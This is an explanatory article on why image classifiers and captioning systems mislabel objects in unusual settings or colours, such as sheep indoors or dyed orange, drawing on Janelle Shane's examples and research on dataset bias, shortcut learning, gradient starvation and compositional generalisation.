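# Why image classifiers mislabel objects in unusual scenes and colours

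## The sheep photographs and how an image classifier chooses a label

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one or more labels from a fixed list, each with a score. Developers build it from photographs that people have already labelled, rather than from a written description of what a sheep, for example, looks like. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program, often millions of them, until its labels mostly agree with the human ones. The program then works well on new photographs that resemble the training photographs. It is less reliable when a familiar object appears in surroundings or a colour that those photographs rarely contained, and may mislabel the object even when it is in plain view.

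Some of the best-known examples come from Janelle Shane's *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), first published on Shane's blog, AI Weirdness, as "Do neural nets dream of electric sheep?" Shane is an optics researcher who also trains neural networks to write unintentional humour. Image classifiers are usually based on neural networks, which are programs built from many layers of simple arithmetic.

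Shane gave photographs of green, treeless hillsides to the image-recognition service of Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business. The service returned tags and a caption that mentioned sheep, but Shane zoomed in, inspected every speck and found none. In a second photograph the sheep were nearby but outside the frame, and the service tagged them anyway. It also tagged that picture "rainbow", probably, Shane thought, because the scene was rainy. In every landscape of this type that Shane tried, the service reported sheep that weren't there.

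The classifier also failed to recognise real sheep in unusual places or colours. It labelled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms or on a leash as dogs, and sheep in cars as dogs or cats. It sometimes labelled sheep in water as birds or polar bears. It labelled sheep dyed orange as flowers, and goats in trees as birds or possibly giraffes.

Shane attributes the errors on empty hillsides to Azure, but does not specify which program labelled each picture of sheep as cats, dogs or flowers. Shane had asked on Twitter for pictures of sheep in unusual places, and writes that most of that thread relied on NeuralTalk2, Andrej Karpathy's free captioning program. NeuralTalk2 therefore probably made most of the errors with real sheep, though Azure may have made some.

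On 3 March 2018 a reader in Lexica's MetaFilter thread *Does anyone have a picture of sheep in a really unusual place?* (2018) gave Azure a painting of Jesus holding a lamb. Azure captioned it "a man talking on a cell phone", with a confidence of 0.47, and returned two scored tags, "person" at 0.98 and "cellphone" at 0.87. None of its tags was for an animal.

### From a photograph to a label

The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, normally three per pixel, for the strengths of red, green and blue. Each layer of the network combines numbers from the layer before it. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as fur or foliage. The last of these layers outputs a list of numbers called features, each measuring how strongly some pattern is present. The network learns these patterns during training, without anyone choosing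 them, and many have no name in English.

The classifier then computes one score per label. It multiplies each feature by a weight, which is another number that training has set, and adds up the results. A toy version with three labels and four features is enough to show what follows. Each feature is 1 if the pattern is in the picture and 0 if it is not, and the weights are invented:

| Feature | Weight for "sheep" | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "flower" |
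|---|---|---|---|
| Woolly texture | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Green ground | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human arms | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Orange colour | −1 | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a photograph shows a lamb held in someone's arms indoors. The wool and the arms give "sheep" a score of 2 + 0 = 2, "dog" 1 + 2 = 3, and "flower" 0 + 0.5 = 0.5.

A function called softmax turns these scores into shares. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all, which makes the shares add up to one. For a label $i$ with score $z_i$:

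$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

For the lamb the three powers are 7.39, 20.09 and 1.65, and their sum is 29.12 after rounding. "Sheep" therefore gets 25%, "dog" 69% and "flower" 6%, and the classifier returns "dog". The same weights give these results for other pictures:

| Picture | Scores (sheep, dog, flower) | Shares (sheep, dog, flower) |
|---|---|---|
| Sheep on grass | 5, 1.5, 0.5 | 96%, 3%, 1% |
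| Lamb in arms, indoors | 2, 3, 0.5 | 25%, 69%, 6% |
| Green hillside, no animal | 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 86%, 7%, 7% |
| Orange sheep on grass | 4, 1.5, 4.5 | 37%, 3%, 60% |

A single set of weights can produce both kinds of error that Shane described. The large weight on green ground raises the score for "sheep" in every photograph with green ground, whether or not it contains an animal, and the lamb loses those three points when it is photographed indoors. This example is not evidence that Azure or NeuralTalk2 contained weights like these.

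Training sets the weights by repeated correction. The procedure runs a labelled photograph through the network and computes a penalty, usually minus the natural logarithm of the share that the correct label received. With the toy weights, the penalty is 0.04 for the sheep on grass and 1.37 for the lamb in arms. The procedure then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the penalty, and goes through the whole collection many times. The penalty depends only on the correct label's share, not on whether the network used the grass or the animal to reach it.

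The toy classifier's list of labels is fixed in advance, and none of them means "a sheep, but in a strange place". The strangeness can only show up as a smaller share for "sheep", and because the shares must add up to one, whatever "sheep" loses goes to "dog" and "flower". A user cannot tell from the result that the scene was strange, because a 25% share for "sheep" might come from a lamb in someone's arms, a blurred sheep or a woolly dog. A developer could add a fourth label for odd sheep, but training it would take many labelled photographs of odd sheep, and the shortage of such photographs is the original problem.

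Softmax also discards how well the picture fits the labels overall. Subtracting 6 from each of the lamb's scores gives −4, −3 and −5.5, but the shares are still 25%, 69% and 6%, because every power of e shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A picture that matches all three labels badly can therefore be labelled "dog" with the same confidence as one that matches them well.

Some systems don't force this choice. *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft captioning system of the period that did not use softmax for its general labels. According to the paper, Microsoft had made the system public as part of Microsoft Cognitive Services, the family of services that included Azure's image recognition. The system put each label's score through a sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, which gives each label its own value between 0 and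 1, and the values don't have to add up to 1. The painting's tags fit this description, since 0.98 and 0.87 add up to 1.85.

With sigmoids, the lamb's scores of 2, 3 and 0.5 become 88%, 95% and 62%. After the subtraction of 6, they become 2%, 5% and less than 1%, so a system of this kind can return no label when nothing on its list fits. This improves on softmax and explains how Azure could return no animal for the painting. The other two problems remain, because the list still has no entry for an odd sheep and the green hillside, with its score of 3, still gets "sheep" at 95%.

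### Captions, boxes and conversations

Shane's examples mix the output of different kinds of program, and the differences affect what an error can mean.

Modern caption generators write a sentence in two steps, as *ROME* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) explains. They first encode the image as one or more lists of features, then decode these into a sequence of words. *NeuralTalk2* encodes the image with a network called VGGNet and decodes the features with a recurrent network, which produces one word at a time and takes the words so far as part of its input. *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions* (Karpathy and Li, 2015) presented the research behind its predecessor. At each word, NeuralTalk2's recurrent network in effect runs a softmax over its whole vocabulary. Like a classifier's labels, the vocabulary is a fixed list, but it is longer. Standard preparation of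 the training captions replaces every word that occurs five times or fewer with a single placeholder for "unknown".

Expectation can therefore affect a caption through the image features, as in the toy classifier, and through the wording, because "a man holding a" makes some next words likelier than others whatever the picture shows. Both could affect captions in Microsoft's system. *From Captions to Visual Concepts and Back* (Fang, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier version, in which detectors for individual words passed their results to a language model (a program that estimates how likely a sequence of words is) trained on more than 400,000 image descriptions. The language model wrote candidate sentences and another model ranked them. Tran and colleagues kept that arrangement but used a stronger image network. In Shane's hillside pictures, Azure included sheep in the tags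 as well as the sentence, which suggests that the wording was not the only cause of the error.

Tran and colleagues also added a separate model that estimated a confidence for each caption. If the confidence was below 0.25, the system replaced the caption with a stock phrase, such as "this image is about" followed by the top label. On a test set of Instagram pictures, captions that human judges rated "good" had a mean confidence of 0.51, and those they rated "bad" had a mean of 0.26. If the 2018 service still used the same scale, the telephone caption's confidence of 0.47 was close to the mean for good captions.

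An object detector draws a box around each object it labels. Azure also did this for the face in the painting, which it labelled male and aged 59. Unlike a tag, a box shows where in the picture the program located the object, but the name on the box still comes from a fixed list.

A vision-language model is trained on images and text together and answers questions about a picture in words. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) explains that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way, so users can show them a photo and ask about it. Typically, an image network turns the picture into features, and a large language model uses these and the question to write the answer piece by piece. Unlike the 2018 classifiers, the model isn't limited to a list of permitted labels, so it can write "a sheep that someone has dyed orange". But it still uses softmax to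 pick each piece of the answer, based on likelihoods learned in training, and can therefore choose a usual description over a correct one.

### What the sheep photographs can establish

Shane's post is a collection of odd cases, like the case reports doctors write, and such reports are good evidence that a thing happens. The wrong labels were seldom arbitrary. An animal in a kitchen was labelled as one often found in kitchens, and an animal on a leash was labelled as one that people walk on leashes. Shane thought the networks matched fur-like texture and a lot of green to "sheep", and fur and kitchen shapes to "cat". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the problem its now usual name, cited Shane's empty hillside alongside the case of a cow that classifiers fail to recognise on a beach. A shortcut is a rule that works on the training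 photographs but does not depend on the object itself.

Shane's thread doesn't show how often these mistakes happen. She was looking for funny errors and had little reason to post a lamb in someone's arms that the program correctly labelled "sheep". Nobody recorded how many pictures were tested, so the same thread could have come from a program that failed on most held lambs or on only a few.

Bad captions were not limited to sheep photographs. When Tran and colleagues had people rate their own system in 2016, the judges called about a quarter of the captions bad or embarrassing on photographs from COCO, a public collection on which the system had trained, and about half on Instagram pictures, many of them filtered or abstract. A system that fails that often will call some lambs dogs for reasons unrelated to whether someone is holding them.

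The obvious remedy is to count such errors, and a standard way to do so appeared in the same year as the post. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach et al., 2018) defined a measure called CHAIR, which divides the number of objects that a caption mentions but the picture lacks by the number of all objects it mentions. A second version gives the share of sentences with at least one invented object. CHAIR counts only objects on COCO's list, so a caption that puts sheep on an empty hillside and names no other listed object scores one out of one. "A man holding a dog" for a man with a lamb scores one out of two. A caption that leaves the lamb out scores zero, so CHAIR detects substitutions and inventions but not omissions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses it to test vision-language models, scoring their answers when asked to describe an image in detail.

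The photographs are even weaker evidence about causes. A lamb in someone's arms differs from a sheep in a field in more than its surroundings. It is younger, it fills more of the frame, its legs are folded or hidden, and the light is different. Any of these differences might have changed the label. Finding out which one did would require changing one at a time while keeping the others fixed.

In *The art of asking nicely*, a later post on AI Weirdness, Shane mentions removing every sheep from a picture that Azure had described as "a herd of sheep grazing on a lush green hillside". Azure returned the same description. This is much better evidence than the original hillsides, because the two versions differed only in the sheep and any traces left by the editing. It shows that Azure could produce the caption without the sheep. However, this is only one picture, and the test doesn't show how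 Azure would have described the same sheep in a different setting, such as on a carpet.

Yu and colleagues later turned the trick into a method for testing captioning systems. Their program erases objects from a photograph, fills the gap to match the background, and asks for a new caption. The caption of the emptier picture should not name anything the first caption didn't, and if the program erased the only object of its kind, the new caption should not name that object either. They made 9,250 pairs of pictures from 226 photographs. On Azure's service, 1,895 pairs broke these rules, and human checkers confirmed a captioning error in 1,670 of them (88%). One photograph can appear in many pairs, so these are not 1,670 separate mistakes. In 41% of the errors across all five systems tested, the caption mistook one object for another, such as a lamb for a dog, and in 34% it left an object out.

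The team also tested Microsoft PowerPoint's automatic descriptions on 100 pictures that had caused an error in one of the five systems. PowerPoint got 46 of them wrong, and in one it described a sheep as a dog. Erasing objects from a picture tests whether the caption changes to match, but it doesn't test how a system labels a sheep in an unusual place.

Outsiders can check only some of the training data. NeuralTalk2's released model was trained on COCO, which anyone can download. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, planned five human-written captions for each training image, so a researcher could count how often sheep appear there without grass. Microsoft's system is harder to check. One of its two classifiers learned 700 visual concepts from COCO, but the other learned about 1,500 objects from pictures the company collected through commercial image search engines,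 and outsiders cannot count what was in those. Shane's explanation for why Azure reported too many giraffes, that the original dataset contained too many, was by her own account a rumour.

The systems are also old. According to a September 2016 note in the documentation of *NeuralTalk2*, a rival release from Google should work significantly better. In October 2020 Microsoft replaced the captioning model it had used in its products since 2015, as boxinli's *Apps can now narrate what they see in the world* (2020) announced on the company's blog. By Microsoft's comparison, the new model was twice as good on one industry benchmark.

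Nobody seems to have published a re-test of the sheep photographs on a current model. The closest is another of Shane's experiments, *ai vs a giraffe with no spots*, from August 2023. A giraffe with a plain brown coat had just been born at a zoo in Tennessee, probably the first since 1972, so photographs of one were unlikely to be in any training set. Shane tested two vision-language models, MMICL and InstructBLIP, on a picture of it. MMICL's replies never mentioned the missing spots. One InstructBLIP reply noted that a brown giraffe was rare, but this did not recur when Shane asked again. When Shane asked whether the giraffe was "striped, spotted, or plain", InstructBLIP answered that it was striped, but the answer changed to spotted when "spotted" came first in the list. Shane then got the same range of answers for an ordinary baby giraffe, so the replies carried almost no information about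 the coat.

Shane called this "very brief and entirely unscientific", and admitted to picking out the models' worst work because it was entertaining. Both models are also far behind those of 2026. But the error had changed since 2018. The older programs had missed the sheep altogether, while InstructBLIP recognised the giraffe but could not reliably report its one unusual feature.

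## Theory: why learning from skewed photographs makes surroundings and colour count as evidence

Sheep spend most of their lives in fields, so most photographs of sheep also show grass. A program trained on these photographs can learn that grass and sheep appear together, as well as what sheep look like. Learning theory explains why the program then treats grass as evidence of a sheep, and why it may never learn much about the sheep themselves.

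### Where the skew comes from

Nature accounts for part of the skew, and photographers add to it. Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, note that people prefer well-lit, well-focused pictures with the subject in the centre. They also tested a commercial labelling service on photographs of cows. It gave "cow" a score of 0.99 for a cow in a pasture, but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for either of two pictures of cows by the sea.

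The people who assemble photographs into datasets make further choices. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) showed that these choices leave detectable patterns, by training simple classifiers to tell which of 12 well-known datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. The best one was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When the test used only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Side views were especially common in one dataset, and another had many racing cars.

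These habits reduced accuracy on other datasets. When Torralba and Efros trained programs to find images containing cars, the average score was 53.4% on new images from the same dataset and 27.5% on images from the others. They suspected several causes, including a neglected one they called negative set bias. A program learns what a car is partly from pictures without cars, and a dataset can hold only a tiny sample of everything that isn't a car. The same would apply to the empty hillsides. If a classifier's training set contains few green hillsides without sheep, little in its training has lowered the score for "sheep" on such a picture.

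Modern datasets are far larger, but neural networks can still tell them apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three large collections from the web, and a network named the correct collection for 84.7% of images. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) attribute this accuracy to image size rather than content. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and shrinking them to a common size leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped the images by content instead, the groups matched the collections little better than chance.

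The big web collections are skewed in similar ways. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked for 4,029 concepts in five collections of captioned images. In every collection a large fraction of the concepts were rare, and concepts that were common in one tended to be common in the others, even though their makers had gathered and filtered them differently. Pooling several such collections would therefore mostly reproduce the skew.

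Combinations of concepts are a harder problem than single concepts because there are so many more of them. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) counted pairs of words in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images. They kept the 21,718 words that each occurred more than 10,000 times. These words can form about 236 million pairs, some of which never appeared in the same caption. Captions only roughly indicate what is in a picture, since few people who post a photograph of a sheep mention the grass.

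### Measuring co-occurrence

A raw count of how often two things appear together is misleading, because common things appear together often by chance. Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) corrects for this. Let $p(a)$ be the share of images that contain $a$, and $p(a,b)$ the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. Then

$$\text{NPMI}(a,b) = \frac{\log\left[\,p(a,b)\,/\,(p(a)\,p(b))\,\right]}{-\log p(a,b)}$$

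Suppose that sheep appear in 2% of the images in some collection and green hillsides in 5%. If the two were unrelated, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of the images, or 0.1%, would contain both. If in fact 1% do, that is ten times as many as chance predicts. With logarithms to base 10, the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 2, so the NPMI is +0.5. Now suppose that sofas also appear in 5% of the images, but only 0.01% show a sofa and a sheep. That is a tenth of what chance predicts, so the top is −1, the bottom is 4 and the NPMI is −0.25. (Any other base gives the same answers.)

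The measure is 1 for two things that appear only together and 0 for two unrelated things, and it approaches −1 as the combination gets rarer. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calculates it for the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO. Toasters and microwaves are a typical pair, toasters and cars are an atypical pair, and toasters and giraffes never appear together. In the paper's tests, current models still did 5 to 11 percentage points worse on atypical pairs than on typical ones.

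The ratio inside the logarithm is also the factor by which the presence of one thing changes the probability of the other. Sheep appear in 2% of all images, 20% of those with a green hillside and 0.2% of those with a sofa, so a hillside multiplies the probability of a sheep by ten and a sofa divides it by ten. A program guessing whether an image contains a sheep will make fewer mistakes if it takes the hillside and the sofa into account.

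### Why "dog" can be the best answer for a lamb

Bayes' rule says how to combine such expectations with what the animal looks like. Take photographs of a child holding an animal, and suppose for simplicity that the animal is always a dog or a lamb. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{lamb}\mid\text{appearance})}{P(\text{dog}\mid\text{appearance})}=\frac{P(\text{lamb})}{P(\text{dog})}\times\frac{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{lamb})}{P(\text{appearance}\mid\text{dog})}$$

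The first ratio on the right is the prior, or what to expect before looking at the animal. The second is the strength of the evidence. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose there are 95 photographs with a dog for each one with a lamb, and that the animal looks pale and woolly, which is ten times as common among the lambs as among the dogs. The odds of a lamb are then 10 to 95, so its probability is only 10/105, or 9.5%, even though the evidence favours "lamb".

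To see what this does to accuracy, take 9,600 such photographs, 100 of lambs and 9,500 of dogs, and sort them by the animal's appearance:

| Appearance | Lambs | Dogs | Probability of a lamb | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmistakably lamb-like | 5 | 1 | 83% | lamb |
| Pale and woolly | 80 | 760 | 9.5% | dog |
| Anything else | 15 | 8,739 | 0.2% | dog |

Choosing the likelier animal in each row gives 96 errors, an error rate of 1%, and 95 of those errors are on lambs. A classifier that called every pale, woolly animal a lamb would correctly label 80 of those lambs, but it would also mislabel 760 more dogs, raising the error rate to about 8%. No other way of labelling the three rows has an error rate below 1%, so the labels with the fewest errors overall are wrong for 95% of the lambs.

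Training pushes a classifier towards this answer. The penalty described earlier, minus the logarithm of the share given to the correct label, is called cross-entropy. If a fraction $q$ of the animals with a certain appearance are lambs and the classifier gives "lamb" a share $p$ for all of them, the average penalty is

$$-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

The penalty is lowest at $p=q$, the only point where its slope is zero. For the pale, woolly animals, this means giving "lamb" a share of exactly 9.5%. A classifier that returns the label with the largest share therefore returns "dog".

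The ratio of 95 to 1 holds for one collection of photographs. In a sheep farmer's album, where children might hold lambs as often as dogs, the same woolly animal would have a probability of 10/11, or 91%, of being a lamb. A classifier trained on the first collection would still estimate that probability at 9.5%. This kind of difference between training images and later ones is called a distribution shift. Shane's appeal for pictures of sheep in unusual places produced an extreme shift, because it specifically collected pictures that are rare elsewhere.

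Colour can work in the same way. Suppose sheep and flowers are equally common in photographs of grass, but the main object is orange in one in 10 of the flower pictures and one in 2,000 of the sheep pictures. Orange then favours "flower" by 200 to 1. If the shape and the wool favour "sheep" by 20 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1 for "flower", which gives "sheep" a probability of about 9%. Combining the ratios this way is valid only if colour and shape vary independently within each category.

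The toy classifier in the previous section already did this calculation, because adding to a score before softmax multiplies the odds. Its weight for orange was 5 higher for "flower" than for "sheep", so orange multiplied the odds of a flower over a sheep by e⁵, or about 148.

### Two faults that look alike

By this calculation, the error is reasonable only if the animal's appearance is weak evidence. A sharp photograph of a lamb's face might favour "lamb" by 10,000 to 1. Even with prior odds of 95 to 1 for "dog", the probability of "lamb" would then be 99%, and the child's arms would hardly affect the answer.

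A classifier may call a lamb in someone's arms a dog for two reasons. The lamb may be small, blurred or half hidden, so that a correct prior that held animals are more often dogs outweighs the weak visual evidence. Or the picture may be clear, but the model never learned what a sheep looks like, because the field was enough to identify sheep in training. The output can be the same in both cases. Retraining only the last layer on balanced photographs can help distinguish them, because the retrained layer cannot use sheep features that the network never learned.

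Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, make a similar distinction. In some tasks, the object alone leaves some doubt about the label, so the best possible predictor on the training data uses the shortcut. In others, which they call perception tasks, the object completely determines the label. They argue that when a model relies on a shortcut in a perception task, the cause must be how the model learns, since the background adds no information.

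Two experiments in *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) both look like failures caused by a shortcut, but they differ in whether the shortcut was the better evidence in training. In one, a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The digits were red or green, and in training the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so even a perfect reading of the shape would have matched only 75% of them, which made colour the better evidence. A normally trained network scored only 23.7% on test pictures with the colours mostly reversed.

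In the other experiment, a network sorted photographs of celebrities into blond and dark-haired. Only 0.85% of the training pictures showed blond men. The network's accuracy was 94.6% on average but only 40.4% on the worst group. Hair colour is normally visible in a portrait and settles the answer, so relying on the prior is hard to justify here. A clear photograph of a lamb also shows enough to identify the animal, which makes it more like the portraits of blond men than the coloured digits.

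Ordinary testing tends to miss both faults. Developers usually test a classifier on a random part of their photographs, which has the same skew as the rest. A classifier that relies on a shortcut therefore passes the test and fails only on data that differ systematically from those photographs. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the positions changed it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

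### How early success slows later learning

The way training changes the weights helps to explain why a network may not learn the sheep. Consider a classifier that only decides between "sheep" and "not sheep". As before, its score is the sum of each feature $x_k$ times its weight $w_k$, and a sigmoid turns this into a probability $p$. Let $y$ be 1 if the picture shows a sheep and 0 if it doesn't. If $L$ is the cross-entropy penalty, its slope with respect to one weight is

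$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=(p-y)\,x_k$$

Training changes each weight in proportion to this slope. The first factor, prediction minus truth, is the same for every feature in the picture. At the start $p$ is about 0.5, so for a photograph of a sheep, an error of size 0.5 drives the changes to both the weight for green ground and the weight for a sheep's shape. Suppose the weight for green ground grows faster. Once the background alone raises $p$ to 0.95, the size of the error is 0.05, and the photograph changes the weight for shape only a tenth as much as it did at the start.

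Photographs of sheep in unusual places can still have a large error after the network has learned the background. If a training set has 99 photographs of sheep in fields and one of a sheep in a kitchen, each field photograph might by then have an error of 0.05, or 4.95 in total. If the network gives the kitchen photograph a 0.05 probability of showing a sheep, its error is 0.95, and that one picture supplies 16% of the remaining training signal. The network could reduce this error by learning what a sheep looks like, but it could also do so by learning something about that particular kitchen.

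*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". (A gradient is the list of slopes for all the weights.) In its simplified model, one feature appears in every example of a category and another appears in only some. The more frequent feature reduces the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

Slow learning could still succeed if training went on long enough, so Pezeshki and colleagues studied where training ends up. They proved that strengthening one feature can reduce the network's final response to another feature that also predicts the label. The proof assumes two labels, a penalty on large weights, and two features of unequal strength whose learning interacts slightly. It also assumes a network so wide that training hardly changes its features and mainly adjusts how much each one counts. Real image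 networks only loosely resemble this case, which is called the neural tangent kernel regime.

In a small demonstration, a network learned to sort points on a plane into two categories. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the categories, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, other training procedures and other network designs did not change this.

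Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation can also be useful when new photographs resemble the training photographs, because ignoring weaker features protects a network from learning chance patterns in the training set. If the sheep in both sets stand in fields, for example, a classifier can rely on grass without losing accuracy.

### Memorising the exceptions

A network that relies on grass will mislabel the lone sheep in the kitchen, yet large networks often label every training photograph correctly. Puli and colleagues showed how a model can do this without learning the right feature.

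In one experiment, a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, was trained on 1,000 artificial examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the correct label, so the model could have relied on it alone. Another was a shortcut that agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The model got every training example right, but it scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing, on new examples in which the shortcut was usually wrong.

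The model relies on the shortcut because training favours small weights. Once a linear model can separate the two labels perfectly, further training with cross-entropy moves it towards the smallest weights that still put every example a fixed distance on the correct side. An input ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight, so the model can use the shortcut while keeping its weights small. The shortcut gets about 100 examples wrong, but the model has so many random inputs that it can identify those examples by their noise. For the sheep in the kitchen, the noise might be a pattern of tiles that never appears again.

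Puli and colleagues proved that this happens with high probability in a linear model if fewer than a tenth of the examples contradict the shortcut, the shortcut is large enough, and there are enough noisy inputs relative to the number of such examples. The result holds even when the model has fewer weights than training examples, so an oversized model is not the only possible cause.

### Why backgrounds and colours have an advantage

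None of this explains why a network would favour the grass over the sheep. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

Researchers built artificial data with two features, a core feature that indicated the right label 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so less often. They amplified the shortcut to make it easier for a network to detect, then compared each trained network with the best possible statistical classifier for the same data. That classifier relies on the shortcut only as much as the statistics justify, so any extra reliance must come from the network. Networks could prefer the shortcut even though it was less reliable, and deeper networks were more biased towards it than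 shallow ones.

Size was one thing that made a feature easy for a network to extract. In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a standard image network was biased towards the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide to the label. Backgrounds would have the same advantage, because they usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. In photographs of birds, the background also influenced a network more than its reliability justified, although the bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time. Colour should be easy to extract too, because it is already present in the numbers for each pixel, whereas a network has to combine many pixels to detect a shape.

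Hermann and colleagues also worked out a theory of how the two properties trade off. It predicts that a network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and $\mu$, a number that grows with predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a $\mu$ of 1.04. The network is therefore more sensitive to the less predictive feature once that feature's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's. The theory assumes a very wide network, tightly clustered data and an approximate formula for the network's behaviour. It predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

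Under the same theory, linear networks have no such bias, yet the linear model of Puli and colleagues relied heavily on a shortcut. The results seem to differ because the artificial data of Hermann and colleagues had no noisy inputs that a linear model could use to memorise the exceptions. Shortcut learning therefore seems to have more than one sufficient cause. Typical image networks combine these conditions, since they have many layers, are trained with cross-entropy and receive plenty of irrelevant detail.

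Availability and predictivity may also be hard to separate in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose as the shortcut agreed more often with the correct label. A skewed collection of photographs could therefore make grass both more predictive of sheep and easier to learn.

Most of these proofs treat the network as linear or as so wide that its features hardly change during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) makes neither assumption. In its artificial task, the label depends on whether two inputs differ, and neither input alone predicts it. The label is a little like a shape, which depends on how its parts relate. A third input, the shortcut, agrees with the label in nearly every example, and the remaining inputs are noise.

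One proof shows that a two-layer network learns the shortcut first, and exponentially fast. The shortcut then hinders learning of the real rule. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that fit the shortcut and 0% on those that contradict it. Without the shortcut, the same amount of training data would have been about enough to learn the real rule.

The proof requires exceptions to be extremely rare, with a share that shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the share stayed constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network does eventually learn the real rule. It also keeps the shortcut, and separate groups of its units handle the two. If image classifiers behave like this, one trained on almost no photographs of sheep away from fields may never learn to recognise the animal, while one trained with a steady few per cent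 of such photographs may recognise it but still give too much weight to the grass.

### Recognising new combinations of familiar parts

Collecting photographs of every combination is unrealistic. The 21,718 words that Qu and Xie counted can form about 1.7 trillion sets of three, such as "sheep", "orange" and "kitchen". A useful classifier therefore has to recognise combinations it has not seen, such as a held lamb when it has seen lambs and held animals only separately. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation.

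A small example shows when a classifier can rely more on the setting than on the animal. Describe each photograph by two numbers, one for the animal (1 for a lamb, −1 for a dog) and one for the setting (3 for a field, −3 for someone's arms). The setting's numbers are larger because it fills more of the picture. Train a linear classifier on a lamb in a field, (1, 3), and a dog in someone's arms, (−1, −3), with positive scores meaning "lamb". The smallest weights that give these photographs scores of 1 and −1 are 0.1 for the animal and 0.3 for the setting. A held lamb, (1, −3), then scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the classifier labels it a dog.

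Adding one photograph of a dog in a field, (−1, 3), to the training set changes the weights. The classifier now has to label the dog and the lamb in the field differently, and the two photographs differ only in the animal's number. The smallest weights that work are now 1 for the animal and 0 for the setting. The held lamb scores 1 and gets the right label, although the training set still contains no held lamb.

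The example works because the animal and the setting contribute separate numbers that the classifier can read independently. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that a model needs something similar if it is to recognise every combination of concepts after training on only some of them. Its list of features for a picture must be a sum of parts, one for each concept. The changes that different concepts make to the list must be at right angles to one another, so that changing the setting doesn't affect how the classifier reads the animal.

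The proof covers concepts with two possible values and a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on top of fixed features. It also requires the classifier to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations it trained on, which is only roughly true of real models. One permitted set, like the example above, contains a starting combination and, for each concept, another combination that differs from it only in that concept.

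Conversely, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) shows that if the features already have this additive form, two combinations for each value of each concept are enough for perfect performance on all the others. In its experiments, generalization to new combinations depended on the variety of combinations in training, and more data alone did not produce it. A few photographs of sheep in barns, cars and kitchens would therefore help more than another thousand of sheep in fields.

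Real networks only partly meet the condition. Uselis and colleagues found that features in three widely used families of image model, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, were partly additive and nearly at right angles to each other. Models with more of this structure did better on unseen combinations. This shortfall in real networks probably explains why ordinary collections, which contain plenty of dogs in fields, have not had the same effect as the one photograph added in the example.

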